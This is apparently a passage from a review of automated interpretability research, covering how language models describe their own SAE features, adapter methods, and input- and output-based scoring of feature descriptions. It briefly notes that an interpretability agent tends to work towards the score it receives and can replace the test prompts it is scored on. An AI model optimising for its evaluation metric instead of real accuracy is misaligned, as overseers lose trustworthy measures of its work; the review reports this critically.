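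Qwen's slow start is probably also due to its map. Each layer has its own map, and 1,024 vectors can cover at most a quarter of the 4,096 dimensions it has to translate. Most of a new feature's vector may therefore lie in directions the map hasn't learned. At this stage Qwen scores well below the untrained Llama, and it needs between 1,000 and 10,000 features per layer to overtake it. Starting with an aligned map would have spared Qwen much of this learning without using any labels. The comparison therefore shows that Llama needs fewer labelled features in this set-up, but not that Qwen would stay so far behind if it started with an aligned map.

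Li and colleagues suggest that the model may need so little training because it can reuse existing circuits and only has to learn to connect them to descriptions. The untrained model can describe many vectors without any labels, which fits this idea.

### Predicting what the model will do

Li and colleagues tested privileged access on two more tasks, in which the explainer predicts the model's behaviour. The correct answers come from running the model, so there are no noisy labels.

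In the first task, a model answers a question such as what Paris is the capital of, while the researchers replace some of its activations with those from the same question about Rome. The explainer receives the text and the inserted activation and predicts whether the answer will change, and to what. In the second, the model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint ("Hint: B"), and the explainer predicts its answer without the hint. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the explainer got the whole prediction right:

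| Task | Model under study | Llama explains | Qwen explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activations | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Replaced activations | Qwen3-8B | 54.1 | 64.0 |
| Removed hint | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.2 | 33.1 |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 14.6 | 62.7 |

On the first task, each model explains itself better than the other model does. This is stronger evidence than the feature descriptions provide, because a general difference in ability would favour the same explainer in both rows. But the advantage comes only partly from reading the activation. When Li and colleagues trained the explainers without it, Llama still scored 45.2 on itself and Qwen 59.9, in both cases higher than the other model scored with the activation. At least half of the advantage remains without the activation. A model may be good at predicting its own answers, which is useful but different from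 describing its internals.

On the second task, Qwen predicts Llama better than Llama predicts itself, so the hypothesis fails for Llama. Li and colleagues instead compare how well each explainer predicts the two models, and note that each does better on itself than on the other. This is a weaker test because one model's answers may be easier to predict than the other's. Llama also seems to have learned little from training on this task, since its untrained version got more predictions right (21.0%) than the trained one.

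Results from other studies of self-prediction conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanations of its own answers helped another model predict the first model's further answers. These self-explanations helped more than explanations of the same answers by models from other families, including stronger models. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which has no hidden reasoning trace that could have given it extra information.

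*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage with nearly the same pair of models that Li and colleagues used. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer, giving each model data about itself and the same data about the other. Each model predicted these effects for the other as well as the other did for itself. The explainers in this study work from text and have no vector to translate, so a model explaining the other doesn't face the disadvantage that Qwen had with Llama's features.

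Work from Li's group also suggests that similarity between models matters. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models on explanations of similar models' predictions. The trained models' explanations were often more faithful to their own behaviour than to that of the models in the training data, but only while the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained models' behaviour.

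## A frozen Llama with a small adapter

Pepper and colleagues keep Llama frozen and train only a small adapter, whereas Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model. Pepper and colleagues' paper appeared in February 2026 and later at the machine-learning conference ICML. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the adapters' descriptions score as well as the external labels in detection and better in generation. Part of that lead comes from choosing the best of several candidate descriptions, which isn't possible with a single external label.

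### The adapter and its variants

The researchers rescale every decoder direction to length 1, pass it through the adapter and insert the result in place of a word's embedding, before the model's first layer. Their prompt follows the one used by Kharlapenko and colleagues. Training adjusts the adapter so that the frozen model assigns a higher probability to the feature's existing label. The labels come from Neuronpedia, for the Llama Scope dictionaries, and from Goodfire, an interpretability company that published its own dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

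The simplest useful adapter is the scalar affine one, $f(\mathbf{h})=\alpha\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}$. The low-rank variant adds a third term:

$$f(\mathbf{h}) = \alpha\,\mathbf{h} + UV^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}.$$

For the 8B model, $U$ and $V$ are matrices with 4,096 rows and $r$ columns. $V^{\top}\mathbf{h}$ reduces the vector to $r$ numbers, and $U$ turns those numbers into an adjustment with 4,096 entries. With $r=64$, the adapter can adjust 64 directions separately, while $\alpha\mathbf{h}$ preserves the rest. A full-rank adapter, $W\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}$, can change every direction independently.

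Pepper and colleagues compared the variants by their loss on held-out features from layer 19 of Llama Scope. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the label's tokens, so lower is better:

| Adapter | Trainable parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\mathbf{h}$) | 0 | 4.834 |
| Scale only ($\alpha\mathbf{h}$) | 1 | 4.543 |
| Scalar affine ($\alpha\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}$) | 4,097 | 1.787 |
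| Scalar affine plus low-rank, $r=64$ | 528,000 | 1.619 |
| Low-rank only, $r=64$ | 528,000 | 1.646 |
| Full-rank ($W\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}$) | 16.8 million | 1.743 |

A loss of 4.834 means that the model gives each token of the correct label a typical probability of about 0.8%. The scalar affine adapter raises this to 17% and the best adapter to 20%. Adding $\mathbf{b}$ to the scale-only adapter lowers the loss by 2.756, while the best adapter lowers it from 4.834 by a total of 3.215. The claim that the bias accounts for about 85% of the improvement comes from the ratio of these two reductions.

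### What the bias contributes

The bias is the same for every feature, so any information about a particular feature has to come from the vector. The bias lowers the loss so much because it acts like a fixed instruction to write in the style of a feature label. The untrained model writes dictionary definitions, while the labels are short phrases such as "numerical values and measurements", and every token in the wrong style adds to the loss even if the meaning is right.

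In the same comparison, a low-rank adapter with $r=4$ and no $\alpha\mathbf{h}$ term gives the model only four numbers about each feature, yet its loss is 2.002, not far above the scalar affine adapter's. This also suggests that the loss depends little on the subject. The 85% is therefore a share of the improvement in predicting the labels' wording, not of the gain in accuracy.

Pepper and colleagues separated style from content by training an adapter on Goodfire labels written entirely in capitals. They varied the injection scale, which changes the strength of the vector relative to the bias. At a scale of 0.5, every description was in capitals, but only 12.6% of the texts written from the descriptions activated the feature. At 2.1, 80% of descriptions were in capitals and 42.8% of texts activated the feature, the highest rate at any scale tested. At 5.5, only 1.4% of descriptions were in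 capitals and 24.6% of texts activated the feature.

At the lowest scale, the model described the event-handler feature as the assistant explaining a new concept. At the middle scales it wrote "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING", and at the highest it described a preposition. The useful scales lie between those where the bias dominates and those where the vector overwhelms it. With the best of six scales used for each feature, the capitals adapter had a hit rate of 60.7%, compared with 61.8% for an adapter trained on ordinary labels, so the style did little harm to the content.

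The same bias seems to work at every layer. One adapter trained on features from all 32 layers did slightly better than 32 adapters trained on one layer each (65.7% against 64.7%, on an easier version of the generation test). This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that their explainer hardly needed the layer number. Pepper and colleagues mention two possible explanations. Directions could keep their meaning from layer to layer, or most of what the adapter learns could be a general instruction unrelated to layers.

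### Why a full-rank map overfits

The full-rank adapter reached a loss of 0.64 on its training features but 1.743 on new ones. It has 16.8 million parameters, and the two dictionaries it learned from contain at most 164,000 features, so it has at least 100 parameters for every label. SAE features also span nearly all of the 4,096 available dimensions, so the adapter can adjust its output for one feature without changing it for most of the others. This lets it memorise labels instead of learning a general rule. The scalar affine adapter treats all directions alike and has almost no gap between training and validation loss.

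Stopping the training early doesn't solve the problem. After one pass through the data, the full-rank adapter's validation loss was 1.691, while the low-rank variant's was already 1.661 and kept falling for two more passes. The full-rank adapter still ended with a slightly lower loss than the scalar affine one, so the extra parameters helped only slightly on Llama. On a smaller dictionary of 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, they raised the loss from 1.960 to 2.327, and even low-rank terms increased it.

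On another kind of vector, the full-rank map worked best. Pepper and colleagues made these topic vectors by recording activations for prompts such as "Tell me about factorials", covering 49,637 Wikipedia topics, and subtracting the average from each. More than 90% of the variation among the vectors lies in about 200 dimensions. A full-rank map can be useful only in those dimensions, so it has fewer than a million effective parameters.

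The topic vectors also have about 17 descriptions each, while SAE features have only one label, so the number of labels might have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers trained a full-rank adapter on topics with a single label each, and its validation loss kept falling. They also gave each Goodfire feature five paraphrases of its label, and the adapter still began to overfit about a third of the way through the first pass. The second test is weaker because paraphrases repeat the original label's errors and add little information.

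### Results by score

For the main comparison, each method had six candidate descriptions per held-out feature, and Pepper and colleagues selected one by its score. The adapters and the untrained model produced their candidates at six injection scales. The external pipeline had only one label per feature, so the researchers tested it once with six copies of the label and once with the label plus five paraphrases written by a language model.

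The detection test uses Delphi with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the scorer and passages from Neuronpedia. In the generation test, the same Llama writes very short conversations that fit the description. The hit rate is the share of conversations in which the feature is active on any token after the first, however weakly. Coverage is the share of features that at least one conversation activated. These are the results for Llama Scope features:

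| Source of the description | Detection F1 | Hit rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar affine plus low-rank, trained on Llama Scope labels | 0.722 | 44.6% | 68.6% |
| Scalar affine, trained on Llama Scope labels | 0.706 | 46.1% | 67.8% |
| Scalar affine, trained on Goodfire labels | 0.677 | 47.6% | 67.1% |
| External label, six copies | 0.722 | 36.6% | 65.5% |
| External label plus five paraphrases | 0.712 | 41.1% | 67.8% |
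| Untrained | 0.577 | 30.1% | 48.8% |

The adapters have clearly higher hit rates than the labels, with standard errors below one point. In detection, the best adapter only ties with the labels, at 0.722. That adapter has a hit rate of 44.6%, while the one with the highest hit rate, 47.6%, scores only 0.677 in detection. Training on Goodfire's labels gave the highest hit rate even on Llama Scope features. Pepper and colleagues suggest that those labels may be better or may suit the chat version of the model.

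Accepting every passage when half of them are active gives an F1 of 0.67. The tied score of 0.722 is only slightly higher, and the untrained model scores below 0.67. Using an 8B model as the scorer may also be lowering the scores.

On Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with Goodfire's features, the adapters score highest on both tests. Their best detection score is 0.760, compared with 0.701 for external descriptions, and their best hit rate is 69.7%, compared with 60.4% for the labels with paraphrases. The untrained model is again behind in detection. The improvement from 8B to 70B can't be attributed to a better explainer alone, because the larger model also writes the test conversations and does the scoring, and the features come from a different dictionary.

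### Why detection and generation disagree

Pepper and colleagues select the description separately for each test, so the two scores in a row of the table often belong to different sentences. They examined the features on which the two choices differ most, using the 70B adapters. Two examples show the pattern:

| Feature | Selected by | Description | Detection F1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
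| 6603 | Detection | "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" | 0.86 | 0% |
| 6603 | Generation | "Windows operating system release history and timeline" | 0.00 | 100% |
| 10243 | Detection | "Syntactic formatting patterns in programming languages" | 0.95 | 0% |
| 10243 | Generation | "SIMD instruction patterns in assembly code" | 0.17 | 100% |

In detection, the scorer is given passages and only has to recognise the ones that fit the description. With the broad description of feature 6603, it can accept passages about software and reject ones about, say, cooking. In generation, the model has to choose a subject itself. Asked for a conversation that explains software, it might write about cloud storage or spreadsheets, and the feature would stay at zero. The description of Windows releases gives it a subject that activates the feature.

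Pepper and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a core of concepts that activate a feature strongly from a periphery that activates it less reliably. A broad description includes the periphery, so it misses fewer active passages, while a specific one focuses on the core. The injection scale also affects how specific a description is. At small scales the bias pushes the model towards general categories, and at large scales the vector contributes more detail. For 17 of the 20 features with the largest disagreements for each adapter, the description with the best hit rate came from a larger scale than the one with the best detection score.

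These are the most extreme cases among 1,000 features, but they show that either score can be misleading alone. An F1 of 0.00 means that the scorer, using the description of Windows releases, accepted none of the passages that activate the feature. If the scorer was right, the description names one thing that activates the feature but misses all the activating passages in the sample. The broad description may be just as inaccurate because it covers too much. Most passages about software might leave the feature at zero, and a test that takes its inactive passages from unrelated text can't detect this.

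External labels tend to do well in detection because an explainer that summarises several passages usually names a category. The adapter's candidates at larger scales are more specific, which helps them in generation.

### The event-handler example

The paper's main example, which Pepper and colleagues acknowledge they cherry-picked, is feature 41101 from Goodfire's dictionary, the event-handler feature that the untrained model defined as a small hill. The external label mentions only a code snippet and had a hit rate of 2%, because most code snippets have nothing to do with event handlers. The untrained model's definitions scored 0%, 17% and 3% at three injection scales. With the adapter, the model wrote "Event listener and callback function definitions in code" at the smallest scale and similar descriptions at the other two. These three descriptions scored 100%, 98% and 100%.

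With the adapter, a good description of this feature no longer depends on finding the right scale, but the difference between the two methods is usually much smaller than in this example. Across the held-out Goodfire features of the 8B model, the best adapter's hit rate was 59.2%, compared with 50.8% for the labels and 56.1% for the labels with paraphrases. The labels also fail completely about as often as the adapter's descriptions. At least one conversation activated the feature for 87.2% of the labels, 87.7% of the adapter's descriptions, and 89.5% of the labels with paraphrases.

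Labels that are too general do occur elsewhere. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature for the programming language Dart that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written from that label didn't activate the feature at all.

### Six candidates against one label

Selecting the best of six candidates raises the score even if all six are equally good, because some will score high by chance. Pepper and colleagues therefore score all six once, keep the highest-scoring one, score it again with a new random seed, and report only the second score.

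Because the six copies are identical, choosing among them can't improve the description, and any gain in score is luck. The best of their six first scores averaged 41.9% in hit rate and 0.821 in detection, but these fell to 36.6% and 0.722 after rescoring. The adapters' scores also fell, by about three points in hit rate and 0.09 in detection for the low-rank variant. Without rescoring, every method's scores would have been much too high.

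Rescoring removes the luck but leaves another imbalance. Six copies amount to one description, while the adapter has six different sentences to choose from. The gap between 36.6% and 44.6% therefore compares the adapter and a selection step with a label that had no selection at all. The paraphrases are a better rival because they give the external pipeline something to choose from:

| Test features | Label, six copies | Label plus paraphrases | Adapter |
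|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 36.6% | 41.1% | 44.6–47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Goodfire | 50.8% | 56.1% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 38.9% |

Choosing among paraphrases adds 4.5 to 6.5 points without any new information about the feature. This closes between two fifths and two thirds of the gap on Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the adapter and the dictionary, and all of it on Gemma. The paper's abstract gives the 70B result as 70% against 50%, but that comparison uses the single label. The lead is about half as large when the comparison uses paraphrases.

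Paraphrases did not help in detection, scoring 0.712 against 0.722 for the copies. The tie in that test therefore compares an adapter description chosen from six with an external label that gained nothing from selection. The result for a single adapter description at a fixed scale would be more useful to someone who doesn't plan to score the candidates.

The paraphrases are still a limited baseline. If the label has the wrong subject, all five rewordings probably will too, whereas the adapter's candidates can cover six different subjects. An external pipeline could also produce descriptions that differ in substance by sampling different passages or using several explainers. Parkhamchuk and Payne's script beat Delphi by choosing among alternatives in this way. Six such descriptions per feature would be a fairer comparison for the six injection scales.

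Selection also makes self-interpretation less convenient. Pepper and colleagues note that writing descriptions requires no SAE once the vector is available. But choosing among them by hit rate requires the SAE's encoder to check whether the feature is active. With ten conversations per candidate, it also means writing sixty conversations per feature and running the model on all of them. Choosing by detection score requires a scorer and activating passages, which an external explainer could have used to write a description. The researchers estimate that generation scoring took about 59 GPU-hours for the 70B model.

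### Adapters and LoRA-trained explainers

Most other trained explainers use LoRA. Pepper and colleagues regard LoRA and the adapter as complementary. LoRA-trained explainers can answer many questions about an activation, and some have recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model. With the adapter, the frozen model can only describe what a vector means, but it is easier to say what the training changed.

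Results on other dictionaries give some support to the researchers' claim that a small adapter is less likely to pick up spurious patterns. The scalar affine adapter trained on Llama Scope labels had a hit rate of 52.1% on Goodfire features, about as good as Goodfire's own labels. The low-rank variant's extra capacity lowered its loss on Llama Scope, but its hit rate on Goodfire features was only 42.1%. LoRA adds even more capacity, but it changes the model in a different way, so it won't necessarily cause the same drop in hit rate.

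Li and colleagues' LoRA-trained explainer scored slightly higher than Neuronpedia's labels in simulation, and the adapter at the same model size tied with those labels in detection. These similar results suggest that training a few thousand parameters can achieve much of what LoRA training does, though the scores aren't on the same scale and the two studies used different versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

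### Training without feature labels

The adapters described so far learn from an external pipeline's labels. The scalar affine adapter's performance improved with more labelled vectors up to about 20,000 to 30,000, then levelled off. The topic vectors don't need such labels, since they require only prompts and descriptions of Wikipedia articles, which Claude wrote from the titles.

Without training on any SAE features, a scalar affine adapter trained on these topics had a hit rate of 39.3% on Llama Scope features, above the external labels' 36.6% and slightly below the paraphrases' 41.1%. Its detection score was only 0.519, lower than the untrained model's. Given a vector of zeros, a topic-trained adapter for Llama described the Russian composer of *Eugene Onegin*. This suggests that its bias term pushes descriptions towards specific people and things, which would lead a scorer to reject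 many active passages.

On held-out topic vectors, the full-rank adapter's descriptions ranked the right topic first among about 50,000 in 93.7% of cases, compared with 1.3% for the untrained model. Pepper and colleagues also tested adapters for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The share of descriptions that ranked the right topic in the top hundred rose from 74% for the 7B model to 85% for the 72B model. When the models were given the topics' names and described them without using those names, the share rose only from 93% to 98%. Larger models therefore seem to be better at reading the vectors, not just more knowledgeable about the topics, although the second test left little room for improvement.

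The researchers then applied a topic-trained adapter to complete activations, which have no external labels. They used 500 questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers immediately but that involve an unstated step. To say where the author of *The Republic* was born, for example, the model presumably has to identify Plato. They generated ten descriptions for each of 32 layers and 20 token positions and looked for the missing name. At least one description contained the name for 91.0% of the questions with the adapter, compared with 56.4% without it.

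With 6,400 descriptions per question, some names could turn up by chance, especially from an adapter that has learned to name famous people. On the questions where both methods succeeded, only 4.26% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name, eleven times the untrained rate. A reader who didn't know the answer would have to pick it out from thousands of descriptions. Searching each question's descriptions for the answers to other questions would show how many matches are accidental.

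## Scoring a description by intervening on the model

Detection, fuzzing, simulation and generation all test whether a description predicts when a feature is active. A description can do this accurately and still be wrong about what the model will write when researchers increase the feature's activation. Researchers who want to change the model's behaviour need to know that effect.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly in passages about competition in business and finance. When they amplify it, the model writes about war. Both observations make sense if the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The description "business competition" might score well in detection, but it would mislead anyone who amplified the feature to get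 more business writing.

This can happen because activating passages are direct evidence only about a feature's encoder row, while the feature's effect on the output depends on its decoder direction and on how later layers process it.

Paulo and colleagues call a feature an "output feature" if its effect on the model's writing is easy to put into words. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. They argue that describing features by their inputs may be hard in highly capable models, because an explainer has to approximate everything the model computed up to that feature. The feature's effect on the output may still be simple to describe.

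### The intervention score

Paulo and colleagues score a description of a feature's effect in four steps:

1. They collect 40 passages that activate the feature, drawn evenly from five levels of activation strength, and cut each passage off at the first active token. Ten of these prompts go to the explainer, and 30 are for scoring.
2. They amplify the feature at the last token of the explainer's prompts. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, sees which next tokens became more probable and writes a short summary, such as "numbers".
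3. The model under study continues each scoring prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified.
4. The scorer, also Llama 3.1 8B, reads each text followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". The researchers record how probable it finds the description as the next words.

The score for a description $z$ is the average difference between the two log-probabilities:

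$$S=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}\log p(z\mid i)-\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}\log p(z\mid g)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $G(x)$ is the distribution of the model's normal continuations, and $G_I(x)$ is the distribution with the feature amplified. Suppose the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 0.1% after normal text and 2% after amplified text. The difference in log probability is $\log 20$, or about 3.

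A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat one word forever, which is very easy to describe. Scores are therefore comparable only at equal strength, which Paulo and colleagues define as

$$\sigma=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's next-token predictions move from their normal values. For each feature, the researchers search for the amplification that produces a chosen $\sigma$.

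The scorer doesn't choose between options, so there is no guessing rate. A score of zero means the intervention made the description no more probable. Even a wrong description might score slightly above or below zero, so Paulo and colleagues use two baselines, one with descriptions shuffled among the features and one with features from an SAE with random weights. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, real features with their own descriptions scored higher than both baselines, especially under stronger interventions.

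Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, but the two scores were for different descriptions. The fuzzing score was for a description written from activating passages, and the intervention score was for one written from changes in the next-token predictions. The result suggests that some features are easier to describe by their effects, but it doesn't show how well a description written from activating passages predicts those effects.

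### The input-based and output-based evaluations

Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply two tests to the same description. One, the input-based evaluation, is a form of generation scoring and doesn't change the model. Given the description, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The researchers run the model on all ten and record the feature's highest activation in each sentence. They then compare the two groups' averages without using a judge, and the description passes if the average is higher for the first five.

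This test is lenient, because one weakly activating sentence out of five is enough to pass if the feature stays at zero in all the unrelated ones. But if the feature is inactive in all ten sentences, the averages are equal and the description fails. A random description will therefore nearly always fail for a rarely active SAE feature, but should pass about half the time for a neuron that is somewhat active on most text, so pass rates for neurons and SAE features are not comparable.

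The output-based evaluation does change the model:

1. The researchers start with three open-ended prompts, such as "I think" and "We".
2. They hold the feature at a fixed value on every token while the model writes up to 25 tokens. They use four values per prompt, two that amplify the feature and two that push it in the negative direction, chosen to shift the model's predictions by set amounts. This produces 12 texts.
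3. They produce 12 texts in the same way for each of two other features, chosen at random.
4. A judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the description and the three sets of texts and must pick the set that belongs to the description.

A random guess is correct one time in three. For a feature described as urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions, one of the amplified texts was a complaint about an epidemic of flies in a restaurant. The texts with negative values were about films, software and other unrelated subjects, so only half of the 12 texts had content the judge could match to the description.

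The two incorrect sets come from random features, which probably concern other subjects. An imprecise description can therefore pass if its topic is roughly right, as it can in a detection test with random inactive passages. If the city-name feature made the model write about Paris, the description "travel" would probably be enough to identify the right set. Taking the incorrect sets from features with similar meanings would make the test stricter.

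### Three kinds of evidence with the same explainer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used these tests to compare three kinds of evidence. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions in each case, so the comparison mostly varies the evidence, not the explainer.

The first kind is the usual one, activating examples. For SAE features, the researchers used existing descriptions from Neuronpedia. They first checked on 1,080 features that their own versions passed the input test about equally often (48% against 46%).

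The second is vocabulary projection. A model chooses its next token by multiplying its final activation by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which produces one score (a logit) per token. The researchers multiply the feature's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ by the same matrix:

$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d}),$$

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step before the multiplication. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest values in $\mathbf{w}$ and the 50 with the lowest, and summarises what they have in common.

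In the third method, token change, the researchers run the model on 32 short random texts, with and without the feature amplified, and average the change in each token's logit. The explainer receives the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most. Unlike vocabulary projection, token change includes the feature's effects through later layers. Both methods need less than a hundredth of the computation required to collect activating examples.

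The study covers thousands of features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the main results, descriptions from activating examples scored higher on the input test, while those from vocabulary projection and token change scored higher on the output test. For Gemma's SAEs on the residual stream (the running sum that connects the layers), the pass rates on the output test were 56.5% for vocabulary projection, 54.9% for token change and 49.2% for activating examples, where chance is 33.3%. Even the best of these is only about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score.

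The results are less clear for the remaining SAEs, some of which take as input the output of a layer's MLP, the part that contains its neurons. The table gives pass rates in percent. "Combined evidence" means the explainer received all three kinds of evidence at once, and "joined descriptions" means the researchers joined the three finished descriptions.

| Features | Test | Activating examples | Vocabulary projection | Token change | Combined evidence | Joined descriptions |
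|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | Input | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 62.7 | 39.1 |
| | Output | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 51.6 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | Input | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 60.4 | 42.4 |
| | Output | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | Input | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
| | Output | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.1 | 37.2 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that these results follow the same trends, but this is clearly true only of the input test, where activating examples lead by 19 points or more. On the output test, the three methods are within five points of one another, with 95% confidence intervals of two to three points in each direction, and activating examples have the highest average on GPT-2's residual stream. So activating examples have a large advantage on the input test everywhere, while the advantage of the other two methods on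 the output test depends on the model and the type of feature.

### What combining the evidence adds

Combining all three kinds of evidence gave a higher pass rate than activating examples alone in every row of the table. The gain was largest on the input test, which is surprising because the added tokens describe outputs. For Gemma's residual-stream features, adding either kind of output evidence to the activating examples raised the input pass rate from about 57% to 67%.

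The extra tokens may give the explainer real information about the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest another explanation: longer descriptions mention more words, so the sentences Gemini writes from them are more likely to contain one that activates the feature. Giving the explainer enough activating examples to make its descriptions equally long would help distinguish between the two explanations.

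Joining the finished descriptions worked better for outputs in the main results, but its input pass rate was lower than that of activating examples alone in all three sets in the table. Having a language model merge the descriptions into one worked worse than either method.

The researchers also read 100 pairs of descriptions of Gemma features in which both descriptions had passed both tests. One description in each pair came from activating examples and the other from vocabulary projection. The two were similar in 41% of pairs. In 23%, the projection description gave a more general version of the same concept, and in another 23% the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. For one feature, the description from activating examples was "References to political events and milestones", while the one from projection was about days,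 weeks and months.

Researchers can also use output evidence to describe features that have no known activating passages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia lists as never active and wrote prompts from their output descriptions and token lists. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. Most of the successful prompts were a single token from the list, and sentences written from the descriptions accounted for only 12% of the activated features. The result is therefore better evidence for the token lists than for the descriptions. Trying the same number of tokens from other features' lists would show how many activations happened by chance.

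### Noise in the output test

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output-based evaluation is "fairly noisy" and use large samples to compensate. The intervention has to be strong enough to have a visible effect but not so strong that the text becomes incoherent. When they doubled the upper strength, amplifying a feature for buying things produced long runs of "purchase purchase purchase". They also found that descriptions based on output evidence changed with the wording of the explainer's prompt. Vocabulary lists suit features that correspond to words, but they may reveal little about other features, such as one that tracks a token's position.

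The judge seems reasonably reliable. The researchers compared it with three graduate students on 100 features, and it passed a statistical test for replacing human annotators. In a separate study, six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features. They preferred descriptions based on activating examples for inputs and those based on vocabulary projection for outputs. This matched the automatic tests, although projection did slightly worse on outputs than it had in those tests. The researchers think people may have trouble noticing small changes spread over many texts.

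### Input and output scores by layer

Vocabulary projection did worse on the output test in early layers and improved in later ones. Paulo and colleagues' intervention scores also rose with depth. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, May 2025) measured this pattern directly on 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

They use no written descriptions. A feature's top 20 tokens under vocabulary projection, a list they call $\ell$, take the place of one. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens, $T$, that appear in the list:

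$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{|\{t\in T: t\in\ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p,\qquad S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{amplified}}-P_{\text{normal}}.$$

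In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

A feature in layer 8 has several spellings of "primary" at the top of its list. It activates on that word and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. A feature in layer 22 has "hair" at the top of its list, with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When Arad and colleagues amplified this feature by the right amount, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd with messy hair.

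A feature with a low output score can still have an effect. When the researchers strongly amplified the "primary" feature, the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The later layers used the feature as information about the input. Token change could predict "school", but vocabulary projection can't because it skips those layers.

The output score identifies features that are useful for steering, or changing what a model writes by amplifying a feature. On AxBench, a public test of steering methods, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average result from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31.

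These results complicate self-interpretation. If a model treats any inserted vector as a word, it should describe what activates the feature when given the "primary" direction, and what the feature makes the model write when given the "hair" direction. A reader might take both as descriptions of what activates the feature. Telling the explainer which layer the vector came from could help, but Li and colleagues' fine-tuned explainer hardly used that information.

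### An agent that describes both sides

One solution is to write separate descriptions of a feature's input and output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that writes both, plus a third description of the connection between them. DAFI can search for tokens that activate the feature, amplify the feature in chosen contexts and revise its descriptions for up to ten rounds.

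DAFI's input score combines how often prompts that match the description activate the feature with how often closely related prompts that don't match it leave the feature inactive. Using related prompts makes the test stricter than using unrelated sentences. The output score is based on the tokens whose logits changed under intervention. It rises when the description covers tokens that became more likely and falls by a penalty when it covers tokens that became less likely. A language model rates the connection between the description and the tokens from 1 to 5.

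On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI averaged 91.4% on inputs, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an agent that describes only inputs. On outputs, DAFI averaged 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for token change. The output comparison is uneven because token change produces one description without feedback, while DAFI revises its description using the same score on which it is later evaluated. If the output score is low, DAFI may also replace the prompts used for the intervention, so the test can change along with the description. Scoring the final descriptions on new prompts would give a fairer comparison.

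This kind of feedback matters because an agent tends to work towards the score it receives. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent also had a tool for amplifying features, but *Automating interpretability with agents* reports that the agent rarely used it because describing effects didn't improve its detection or fuzzing scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better described by their effects.

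Liu and colleagues find differences between the input and output sides far more often. Among 215 features for which DAFI's input and output descriptions both passed, only 29.3% had the same meaning on both sides. In 63.7%, the meanings differed but were clearly connected. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The remaining 7% had no established connection between the two meanings. One of these features responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

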